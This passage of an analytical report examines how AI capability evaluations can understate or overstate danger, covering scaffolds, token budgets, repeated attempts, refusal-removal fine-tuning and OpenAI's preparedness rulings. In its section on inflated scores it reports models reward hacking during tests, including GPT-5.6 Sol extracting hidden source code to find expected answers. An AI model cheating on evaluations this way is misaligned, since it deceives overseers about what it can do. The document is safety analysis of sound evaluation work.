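METR also noted that OpenAI's study didn't cover the case where a biology company with more money than the imagined attacker retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own research and then releases the new weights. Other people could then use the retrained model without doing any of the work.

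### Fine-tuned tests of closed models since then

OpenAI first tried malicious fine-tuning on a closed model, o4-mini. The early draft it gave reviewers included preliminary results from this work, and METR read transcripts of the model's tests. So by summer 2025 OpenAI had done roughly what Adler had been asking for with at least one closed model. In the published paper, however, a comparison of biology scores includes a version of o4-mini trained to remove its refusals, rather than one trained to be as dangerous as possible.

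It is unclear whether OpenAI has since published results for any closed model that it fine-tuned for a dangerous task. In describing its methods for GPT-5.5 and Astra, it mentions only scaffolding and prompting. The results for the fine-tuned o4-mini would be a good first set to publish, since OpenAI has already done the training and published the model's ordinary scores in April 2025.

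## Giving the model tools, time and attempts

A language model only produces text. To attack a network, it needs software, called a scaffold, that runs the commands it writes and sends back the results. Testers have to build the scaffold, and they also set limits on the model's tokens, time and attempts. A poor scaffold or tight limits can lower a model's score even if the testers have removed its refusals and fine-tuned it well.

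### How a scaffold works

In a task like OpenAI's Cyber Range, the imitation of an online retailer's network, a typical scaffold runs in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of tools and the format for writing commands.
2. The model writes some reasoning and a command, perhaps to scan the network for other machines.
3. The scaffold finds the command in the reply, runs it on the attack machine and returns the output.
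4. The model reads the output and writes its next command. A long attack can take hundreds of these rounds.
5. The scaffold keeps a history of the commands and results. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, so the scaffold eventually has to cut or shorten the history.
6. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or exhausts its budget.

Small faults in this loop can look like a lack of hacking skill. If an attack requires an encrypted connection to a second machine and the scaffold can't handle a password prompt, the model may fail at an attack it could otherwise complete. If OpenAI trained the model to write commands in one format and the scaffold accepts only another, the scaffold finds no command in the reply and a correct attack never runs.

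Lost context is a subtler problem. The model might find the administrator's password in round 20 and need it in round 200, by which time the scaffold has deleted round 20 to make space. Compaction reduces this risk by replacing the older part of the history with a summary that keeps the useful facts. In all these cases the tester records the same failure as for a model that can't hack at all, whereas a determined attacker would notice the problem and fix it.

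### METR's test of o1

METR tried to measure how often this happens by examining 152 failed runs from its evaluation of GPT-4o. It attributed 68 (45%) to real limits on the model's ability and 78 (51%) to "spurious" mistakes, which looked easy to fix with general improvements to the set-up. The other six seemed fixable with task-specific changes to the scaffold.

For o1, in December 2024, the estimated share of spurious failures was higher. With a scaffold tailored to it, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. But METR didn't consider this a good upper limit on o1's abilities, according to its summary in the o1 system card, which Mowshowitz quotes. METR's first efforts at tailoring the scaffold had already raised performance significantly, and even afterwards it judged that around 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including failures to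 use the tools correctly. OpenAI hadn't told METR which tool formats it had used in training o1.

Only some of that 70% should count as hidden ability, because METR defines spurious failures broadly, and with earlier models a little work could fix only about half of them. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs. Of the 60 failures, 42 would be spurious, and a little work might fix 21 of those. If all 21 runs then succeeded, the score would rise from 40% to 61%. Some would probably fail later for a real reason, so the gain would be smaller, but still large enough to matter near a danger threshold.

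Mowshowitz thought that better tools might soon raise o1's result from two hours to four or more. He also suspected that spurious failures had lowered OpenAI's own scores for o1 in cybersecurity and autonomy. That is plausible but doesn't follow from METR's result, because the failures METR counted happened in its own scaffold, and OpenAI knew the tool formats that METR was missing. OpenAI warned in the o1 card that longer runs and different scaffolding could bring out more ability than its tests had.

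### Stein-Perlman's examples

Zach Stein-Perlman accused several companies of poor elicitation in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. He wrote that they sometimes leave out crucial tools, or record a failure when a model merely gave up too early or formatted its answer wrongly. Real users can fix such problems. He said his examples were cherry-picked because the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis.

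Only one of these examples concerns OpenAI. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models a single attempt at each AI research task, although people doing real research often get several attempts or can easily pick the best of several outputs. His other examples are about other companies:

- **Anthropic** tested Claude on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It got a score of 0.21 from Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6.
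- **Meta** reported low scores on some cybersecurity tests. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, one score rose from 5% to 100%.
- **Google DeepMind** first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

These cases are good evidence that capable companies can badly underestimate their models, but they don't show that OpenAI did. The criticism about single attempts also doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's tests, since it let o3 try each hacking puzzle 12 times.

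### What ten attempts are worth

If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 20% of the time therefore has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8^10), and a 67% chance in five.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the true success rate is 30%, an attacker who launched five runs would have an 83% chance of at least one complete success. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a reader who saw only one failed attempt could wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 can't take over the network.

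The formula is less reliable when p is an average over many tasks. A model that scores 20% on a set of 100 puzzles might have a one-in-five chance on each, so it would solve about 89 of them if given ten tries at each. Or it might solve the same 20 every time, in which case more tries would add nothing. Most models are probably somewhere in between, which is why Wallace and colleagues' version of the formula has an extra exponent.

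The 89% is useful to an attacker only if they can tell which try worked. In hacking this is usually easy, because a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. In AI research, someone can run the model's code and compare the results. But a person with ten different procedures for growing a virus can't tell which one is sound without expertise or laboratory tests. Even in hacking, failed tries on a live network may alert the defenders.

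So single-attempt scores are most misleading for hacking and AI research, where success is easy to check. Stein-Perlman's complaint about OpenAI is reasonable because it concerns AI research.

Ten full attempts also use ten times as many tokens as one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, kept the total number of tokens the same by comparing one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. It counted the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. With ten short runs, the average success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering. Newer models generally gained less, and some did worse with ten short runs on a mathematics test.

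The gain on the exam is also harder to use in practice. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of the ten answers was correct, but a person who needs to ask a very hard question often can't recognize the right answer.

### OpenAI's advice to outside testers

On May 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidance for the outside organizations that test its models. It recommended that tests of a model's abilities use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. It added that "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure", because a score doesn't measure an ability that the scaffold or budget prevented the model from using. By then, Stein-Perlman had been making much the same complaint about OpenAI and its rivals for about a year.

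For comparisons between models, OpenAI instead recommended keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and using either the same scaffold or a standard set of scaffolds, even though a shared scaffold may not suit every model. It asked testers of its own models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its software for letting a model work on programming tasks. Many customers use Codex, so a test in a more basic set-up could miss things that ordinary users can already do.

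As evidence that scaffolds matter, OpenAI cited its own cyber ranges, where GPT-5.5 performed better with compaction. A tester who left out compaction would have underestimated the model. As evidence that budgets matter, OpenAI cited AISI, which found that raising the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concluded that testers should describe a score that is still rising as performance under that budget, not as the limit of the model's ability.

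OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 59% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. A model that went from 10 to 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones would have improved by 60% in relative terms but by only 19 percentage points. "Up to" also means that 59% was the largest gain, so the typical gain was smaller.

AISI's later analysis of The Last Ones supports the general point with some exceptions. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had leveled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to lack the ability to get further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, probably leveled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

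### How much a larger budget helps

AISI, alongside the AI security company Irregular, has also measured how token budgets affect performance on shorter hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Before November 2025, most models leveled off early because they lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

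Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 5 points, for example, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 22. The next 5 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5 after that another 100 million. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase could be enough to move the model over a danger threshold.

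At 50 million tokens, an AISI run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A serious attacker could easily afford that, but a full test is expensive because testers need many tasks and several runs of each. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run and a 20% success rate, it would be $50. Testers can calculate this at several token budgets to find the one with the lowest cost per success. The model almost never succeeds when the budget is too small, while an overly large budget means paying to continue runs that went wrong much earlier.

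AISI's *More compute, more capability* helps explain why small budgets are such a problem. Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens a model needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task would take billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tend to be the most relevant to danger. The Last Ones would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

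The limit also changes the apparent speed of progress. AISI estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that would take a person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the figure was roughly 14 hours. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A company that used small budgets to forecast when its models would become dangerous could overestimate how much time it has.

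Bigger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that testers usually allow with much larger ones, averaging over six models:

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
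| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software tests already had large budgets, which may be why they gained so little. But HealthBench's score also barely changed, even though its budget was tiny. AISI suggested that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. Defensive security work may also benefit less. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared attacking with defending and found that scores on hacking puzzles rose with spending, but that spending more did not reliably help models investigate attacks.

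This makes the budget complaint strongest for OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's automated biology tests consist mostly of questions about knowledge and laboratory procedures, and the model can't try out its answers. None of AISI's benchmarks tested dangerous biology, so the effect of the budget there is uncertain. The exam and the medical questions are probably the nearest comparisons, but they gave opposite results.

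### OpenAI's own system cards

OpenAI wrote its guidance for outsiders, but version 2 of the Preparedness Framework sets a similar standard for the company's own tests. Readers can therefore fairly judge OpenAI's system cards by that guidance, which calls for a full account of the scaffold and the budget.

OpenAI's system cards describe its test set-ups only in part. In the o3 card, from a year before the guidance, OpenAI gave the number of attempts for its hacking tests and described the attack machine. In the Astra card, from September 2026, it said how many hours the model took to develop its attacks on a browser and an operating system. But its general description of how it elicited Astra's abilities mentions only scaffolding and prompting, which is too vague to show that the set-up was the strongest available. It is also unclear from the guidance whether the GPT-5.5 scores OpenAI used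 for its ruling came from the scaffold with compaction.

GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.5, is the same underlying model but uses extra computing in parallel when it answers. OpenAI generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for Pro, and tests Pro separately when it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or safeguards. This policy is clearer than what OpenAI published about o1 pro in 2024. But a capable user could reasonably pay for Pro, so by OpenAI's own advice the strongest credible set-up for GPT-5.5 should include it, or something equally powerful. Giving the ordinary model several attempts may be enough for hacking puzzles, but it would be less convincing for a long task, where the extra computing could help at every step.

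The missing detail hardly matters when OpenAI rules that a model is dangerous. It matters more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI decided that none of its three GPT-5.6 models reached High (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI reached the same conclusion about Astra. If Astra's score on the test of bugs from OpenAI's own research came from one attempt at each bug, the best of several attempts could score noticeably higher. A researcher using Astra could often run the code to see which fix worked.

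Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in the talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that a single score hides trends that matter for safety. He proposed plotting performance against computing power and updating preparedness frameworks to allow for realistic heavy use.

OpenAI has also become more helpful to outside testers. METR had to test o1 without knowing its tool formats, but for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex.

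### When a score is too high

A strong scaffold and a large budget can also make a model look more capable than it is, because they give it more chances to cheat. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, means getting a high score through a shortcut the testers didn't intend, such as finding the file with the answers. If a model cheats undetected in 5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one false success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Testers who take the best of ten attempts therefore have to check that the model didn't cheat in that attempt.

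Reward hacking inflated METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5.4's results at first implied a horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, and without them the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI included the case in its guidance as a warning.

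The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
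| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each of these treatments has a problem. Counting a cheat as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which made the confidence interval very wide.

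METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based that judgment on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

In July 2026, AISI reported that it had also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The evidence that larger budgets raise scores comes partly from tests like these, so some of the measured gain could be false. Cheating is unlikely to explain all of the gain, since scores also rose on many other kinds of task, but testers can find out how much it does explain only by reading the transcripts of successful runs as carefully as those of failed ones.

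## Turning test scores into a ruling

After the tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group must use the scores to recommend a ruling on the model. A high score supports a firmer conclusion than a low one. If a model breaks into a well-protected browser, it has that ability, but a model that fails might still succeed under conditions the testers didn't try.

### Lower and upper bounds

Call the model's test score S. As long as the model didn't cheat or see the answers in advance, S is a lower bound on its ability, because the model can do at least that well. To rule out danger, OpenAI needs an upper bound, a level that even a capable and determined user couldn't exceed. The distance between the two is the elicitation gap, G. It can come from testing an unfinished version, leaving some refusals in place, skipping fine-tuning, or using weak tools and small budgets. If T is the score at which a model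 would really be dangerous, a ruling of "not reached" holds only if

S + G < T

with G set at the largest plausible gap, not the most likely one.

In an invented example, a model scores 45 on a test, and the danger level is 60. If the gap (G) between that score and the best anyone could get out of the model is at most 10, the model can reach no more than 55, and the ruling that it is below the danger level stands. If G could be 20, someone might get 65, and the ruling fails, although the test score is the same. Anyone defending the ruling therefore needs evidence besides the score that G is less than 15.

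The most likely gap isn't enough to base a ruling on. Suppose a model scores 45, and there is a 90% chance that the gap is 10 and a 10% chance that it is 20. The average gap is 11, which puts the model at 56, safely under the line. But there is still a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, which is a lot for a policy about harms that could kill thousands of people.

Four small shortfalls that each lower the model's score by 4 points could together lower it by 16, which is enough to overturn the ruling even though none would do so alone. The combined effect may be smaller, because the shortfalls can overlap. For example, better tools might prevent some of the same mistakes that fine-tuning would have trained away.

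Now suppose the model scores 65. Poor elicitation may have lowered that score but can't have raised it, so a ruling of "reached" stands however large G is. Poor elicitation undermines only rulings of "not reached", including the common ruling that a model is High but not Critical, because "not Critical" is a claim about the most the model can do.

A company can allow for G by acting at a lower score. In the invented example, a company that expected a gap of up to 15 would treat any model scoring 45 or more as dangerous. OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High in biology don't appear to work this way. Three of the four are set at the score of an 80th-percentile expert, and the fourth at the score the experts' most common answers would get. OpenAI doesn't describe any of them as a danger level lowered to allow for a gap. They could still be well below the true T, since nobody knows how good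 at troubleshooting a model must be before it can guide a novice.

### OpenAI's position and the critics' reply

OpenAI agrees that S is a lower bound. It repeated its warning from the o3-mini card in the o3 card and, 17 months later, in the Astra card.

OpenAI's defense is that its Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence as a whole, including doubts about the methods, rather than deriving a ruling mechanically from a score. OpenAI cited this "holistic process" to METR when discussing gpt-oss. The approach is reasonable because the tests measure different things on different scales, and an experienced reader of transcripts may see that a model failed for a trivial reason or nearly succeeded.

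OpenAI also relies on what it learns after release. In the GPT-5.6 card, it said it would start with conservative safeguards for the GPT-5.6 models, adjust them in light of real use, and keep running automated attacks on them throughout deployment. For Astra, it promised a round-the-clock team to respond to newly found jailbreaks. Users will try things that no test team would think of, and when a model is closed, OpenAI can see much of what they do.

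But monitoring can reveal an underestimated ability only after someone has used it, and only if OpenAI recognizes that use. A user who gets help with a failed virus culture may look like any other virologist. Monitoring after release also comes too late for a Critical ruling, which is supposed to trigger safeguards during the model's development.

Critics reply that a lower bound plus good judgment doesn't make an upper bound unless someone estimates G, and OpenAI hasn't published an estimate. Stein-Perlman complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI didn't explain how it had reached its conclusion about o3 in biology, or what results would change its mind. He added that outsiders couldn't tell how bad the under-elicitation was. According to OpenAI's summary, METR made a milder version of this point about its own work on o3, that accounting for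 known elicitation gaps might be important for robust assurances of safety.

The critics are right about this, and the estimate wouldn't have to be precise. If OpenAI wrote that a skilled attacker could probably add no more than 10 points to a score, and explained why, other people could check the reasoning and try to exceed that figure. OpenAI came closest in the gpt-oss study, which compared the original model with a version trained to be as dangerous as possible. But the study covered one open model, and OpenAI hasn't used the result to estimate how much other models' scores could rise.

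### When a test overstates the danger

The inequality assumes that test scores fairly measure real-world danger. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay doubted this, arguing that tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project, remember earlier work or go on learning, and that this explains much of the difference between high scores and practical usefulness. If so, under-elicitation is a much smaller problem, because the scores already overstated what models can do in practice. Another commenter disagreed, saying that they were already using Claude Sonnet 4 to find unknown software flaws and that anyone who couldn't get it to do so lacked the skill.

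Scores can also be too high because a model has seen the material before. In ExploitBench, a model is given a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the fix, and must build a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. In one task, it couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different published one and used that. OpenAI warned that prior exposure might have inflated the results.

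Let V be the number of points by which a test overstates the danger. The condition for "not reached" becomes

S + G − V < T

In the invented example, a gap of 20 points overturned the ruling. If the test also overstates the danger by 10 points, the total is 45 + 20 − 10 = 55, and the ruling stands. A badly elicited test can therefore produce the right ruling because two errors offset each other.

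It would be unwise to count on this, because the two errors have different causes and nothing makes them the same size. If V is only 2, the total is 63 and the model is dangerous. V is likely to be smallest in cybersecurity when the test is to break into real, current software, because that task is very close to the dangerous act. Cybersecurity is also where the evidence that more tokens and better tools raise scores is strongest. In biology V could be large, since a model can answer a question about a failed experiment without being much use to a beginner at the bench.

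Anyone who uses V to excuse low scores must accept that it also weakens high ones. If a test overstates danger by 10, a model that scores 65 is really at 55. A "reached" ruling can therefore be wrong because the test is misleading, though not because of under-elicitation. The commenter who raised the objection ran into a form of this problem, because if tests reveal so little, it was hard to see why Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous in biology and that Sonnet 4, released with it, was not.

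### OpenAI's rulings from 2024 to 2026

A ruling can be right even when the reasoning behind it is faulty. Meta badly underestimated its model's hacking scores, but Stein-Perlman noted that the model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was still right. For each of OpenAI's rulings, it is therefore worth asking both whether better elicitation could have changed it and whether later evidence contradicted it.

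| Model | Date | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium | Low | Low (then called model autonomy) |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Around the end of 2025 | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
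| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

### o1

Better elicitation could easily have raised o1's low ratings to medium, but probably not to high. A medium rating wouldn't have stopped the release.

Later results support that. When OpenAI tested o3, it also ran o1 on two simulated break-ins. One was the online retailer's network. In the other, which was much simpler, the model had to find a password left in a file, log in to a second machine and exploit a faulty program there. According to OpenAI, o1 couldn't complete either when given only the goal or a rough plan. It managed the simpler one only when it also had part of the solution code. These were OpenAI's own tests, and its scaffold may have had weaknesses, but a model that needed that much help was probably a long way from high.

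### o3

The o3 ruling in biology is the one that better elicitation could most easily have changed. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, so by its own account T − S was small. Its results on four biology tests were mixed:

- On long written questions about creating a biological threat, the refusal-free o3 did well enough that OpenAI said the test was reaching its ceiling.
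- On virology troubleshooting, o3 beat the average human score of 40%. So did the much older GPT-4o, so a pass meant little.
- On hands-on know-how, o3 beat the 63% of an expert at the 80th percentile but not the 80% that the experts' most common answers scored.
- On ProtocolQA, the best version of o3 beat the median expert but missed the 54% line.

Stein-Perlman read these results as showing that o3 matched or substantially outperformed experts on every test after the first. That is somewhat generous to o3, because on two of the tests the result depends on which expert score is used. But OpenAI's ruling depends on the same choice. On the know-how test, o3 had already passed a danger level of 63%, but not one of 80%. Web browsing alone added about 7 points to the launch candidate's score on that test, so a modest gap couldn't be ignored.

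OpenAI explained its ruling by saying that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but that this added limited risk because such experts already know a great deal. The High threshold concerns novices. The distinction between experts and novices is fair, but all four tests measured the model's answers, not what a novice could do with them.

OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching High in biology, and it treated ChatGPT agent as High in July. This shows that o3 was close to the threshold, but not that the ruling on it was wrong, since the agent was a different system. Some later evidence supported the ruling. After OpenAI corrected a fault in ProtocolQA that had inflated its models' scores, o3 no longer beat the median expert.

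In cybersecurity, o3 was further from the threshold. It failed even the simpler break-in when it wasn't given part of the solution. In independent tests by the security company Pattern Labs, it solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs thought o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. A good scaffold might have improved these results a lot without making o3 an autonomous hacker.

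The weaker part of OpenAI's argument was its appeal to o3's 59% on professional-level hacking puzzles, which it judged too low to indicate danger. Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI's Deep Research tool had scored 70% on such puzzles without using the internet, and that OpenAI never said what score would indicate danger. Without that threshold, even accurate measurement wouldn't show whether the ruling was safe.

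Because the ruling put o3 below High, the policy didn't require OpenAI to write a report on its safeguards. OpenAI said it had still put significant protections in place in the areas the policy covers, so the ruling may have made less practical difference than it seems.

### Ruling High as a precaution

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. A precautionary ruling is a natural response to the possibility that tests understate a model's abilities. The company only has to admit that the model might have reached the threshold with better elicitation, even if its test score doesn't show that it did.

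Better elicitation couldn't have overturned this ruling, although it might have turned a precaution into a firm finding. Only evidence that the tests overstated the danger could reverse it, such as a laboratory study in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it. OpenAI has made no such reversal. The card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, says OpenAI treats it as High in biology, like its other recent models, and Astra's High rating in September 2026 was still precautionary.

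OpenAI took longer to reach High in cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was now planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High, but it did not yet apply this precaution to its rulings. It still ruled that GPT-5.2-Codex was "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High, though it expected its models to reach High in the near future.

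OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March, as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. These safeguards build on those for GPT-5.3 Codex.

OpenAI twice ruled a model just below High, forecast that its models would soon cross the threshold, and then treated one as High within about three months. The forecasts were good, but they also suggest that an elicitation gap equal to only three months of progress could have changed either earlier ruling. On the capture-the-flag exercise, three months of progress added 49 points. Better elicitation might therefore have led OpenAI to rate GPT-5.2-Codex High. The next model's rating doesn't show that GPT-5.2-Codex should have been rated High, since new training may have supplied the missing ability.

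### GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026 OpenAI ruled that GPT-5.6 Sol was High but not Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI said that in testing, Sol could find flaws and build pieces of attacks but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. Hardened targets have the kinds of defenses that well-run organizations use.

Under-elicitation doesn't undermine the High half of this ruling. "Not Critical" rests on Sol's failure to produce a complete attack, and a better scaffold or a larger budget could in principle have let it turn the pieces into one. Outside tests suggest that Sol wasn't hopelessly far from doing so. Irregular later compared Sol with Astra and found that Sol solved 6 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, and 34 of 226 challenges involving flaws in real software and hardware.

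The best later evidence comes from AISI. Many simulated networks contain a route planted for the attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder simulated company network called Zero Energy. It had no planted route, and its design had been through a security review. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The comparison model, Sol, failed every attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

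This result supports the ruling more strongly than another OpenAI test would have, because a different team using its own methods also failed to get a complete attack out of Sol. It is still only a lower bound on Sol's ability. If Sol had 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, 12 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 22% at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.78^12 is about 0.05.

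The Hugging Face break-in, also in July, is a reason to be less comfortable with a ruling that depends on models failing to attack many hardened systems, but it isn't clearly a counterexample. In its August and September statements about Astra, OpenAI said that Astra wasn't involved but didn't name the models responsible. One break-in also doesn't show that a model could attack many such systems.

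### Astra

Four weeks after publishing Sol's ruling, OpenAI had to decide about Astra. It based its August 7 statement on tests from the previous few days and said it had reached its conclusion only the night before. OpenAI said early results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, but it didn't say Astra had reached it. In terms of the inequality, S might still have been below T, but OpenAI could no longer show that S + G was below T.

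OpenAI restricted networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights and paused some of its work before it had a final answer. Precautions are burdensome at this level, but a company should act this way if it treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

By September 1, OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets". It had several kinds of evidence:

- To get around the problem of familiar flaws, it built a new version of ExploitBench with 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. OpenAI reported that it also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
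- On 22 challenges built around software like that in OpenAI's own systems, nearly all with previously unknown flaws, Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on 1.
- In the exercise that OpenAI's security staff supervised, Astra built working attacks on a browser and an operating system.

That exercise used a strong set-up, with the standard Codex software, the highest reasoning setting, web access and up to 64 copies of the model working as assistants. Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, including attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but failed all seven in the hardest group. OpenAI said Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

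The targets also differed, so the set-ups alone may not explain the contrast. But the contrast shows how a ruling can depend on who does the testing. With only Irregular's results, OpenAI could have written much the same sentence about Astra as it had about Sol, and ruled Astra High. Once OpenAI's own staff had seen Astra succeed, Irregular's failures couldn't negate that result.

Better elicitation couldn't have lowered Astra's rating in cybersecurity. The ruling could be wrong only if the evidence overstated the danger, and there is some room to argue that it did. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit flaws in "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI gave detailed accounts of attacks on two. OpenAI had to use some judgment to count that as "many", although Irregular's examples add to the range.

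Later evidence supports OpenAI's judgment. EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts on AISI's Zero Energy network and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The other route is to carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. Attacking a whole company network that no one had set up for the purpose is much closer to that than solving a puzzle with a known answer.

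Astra's "not reached" rulings are less secure. OpenAI ruled Astra below Critical in biology because it missed the indicative threshold on all four of the new prediction tests, but SecureBio saw progress on more practical work. A version of Astra without refusals could rebuild biological AI models from published papers to 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that produced workable protein designs within the task's limits. These results suggest that OpenAI's four tests don't measure every ability that is improving, though they don't contradict the ruling, since rebuilding a published model is very different from creating a new pathogen.

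A larger test budget might have moved Astra over the threshold for a High rating in AI self-improvement. Its successor was rated High, which could mean either that Astra narrowly missed the threshold or that progress between the two models was fast.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

The August statement was about the model that OpenAI released on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra, and the company answered it two days before the release. GPT-6.2 Astra is the successor, released on November 17 with a smaller companion, GPT-6.2 Sol. Because the names are similar, the ruling on GPT-6.2 Astra is easy to mistake for the answer to the August statement.

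In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating in AI self-improvement, a level it ruled that GPT-6.2 Sol hadn't reached. The cybersecurity ruling is consistent with the September decision on GPT-6 Astra and has strong outside support, since GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

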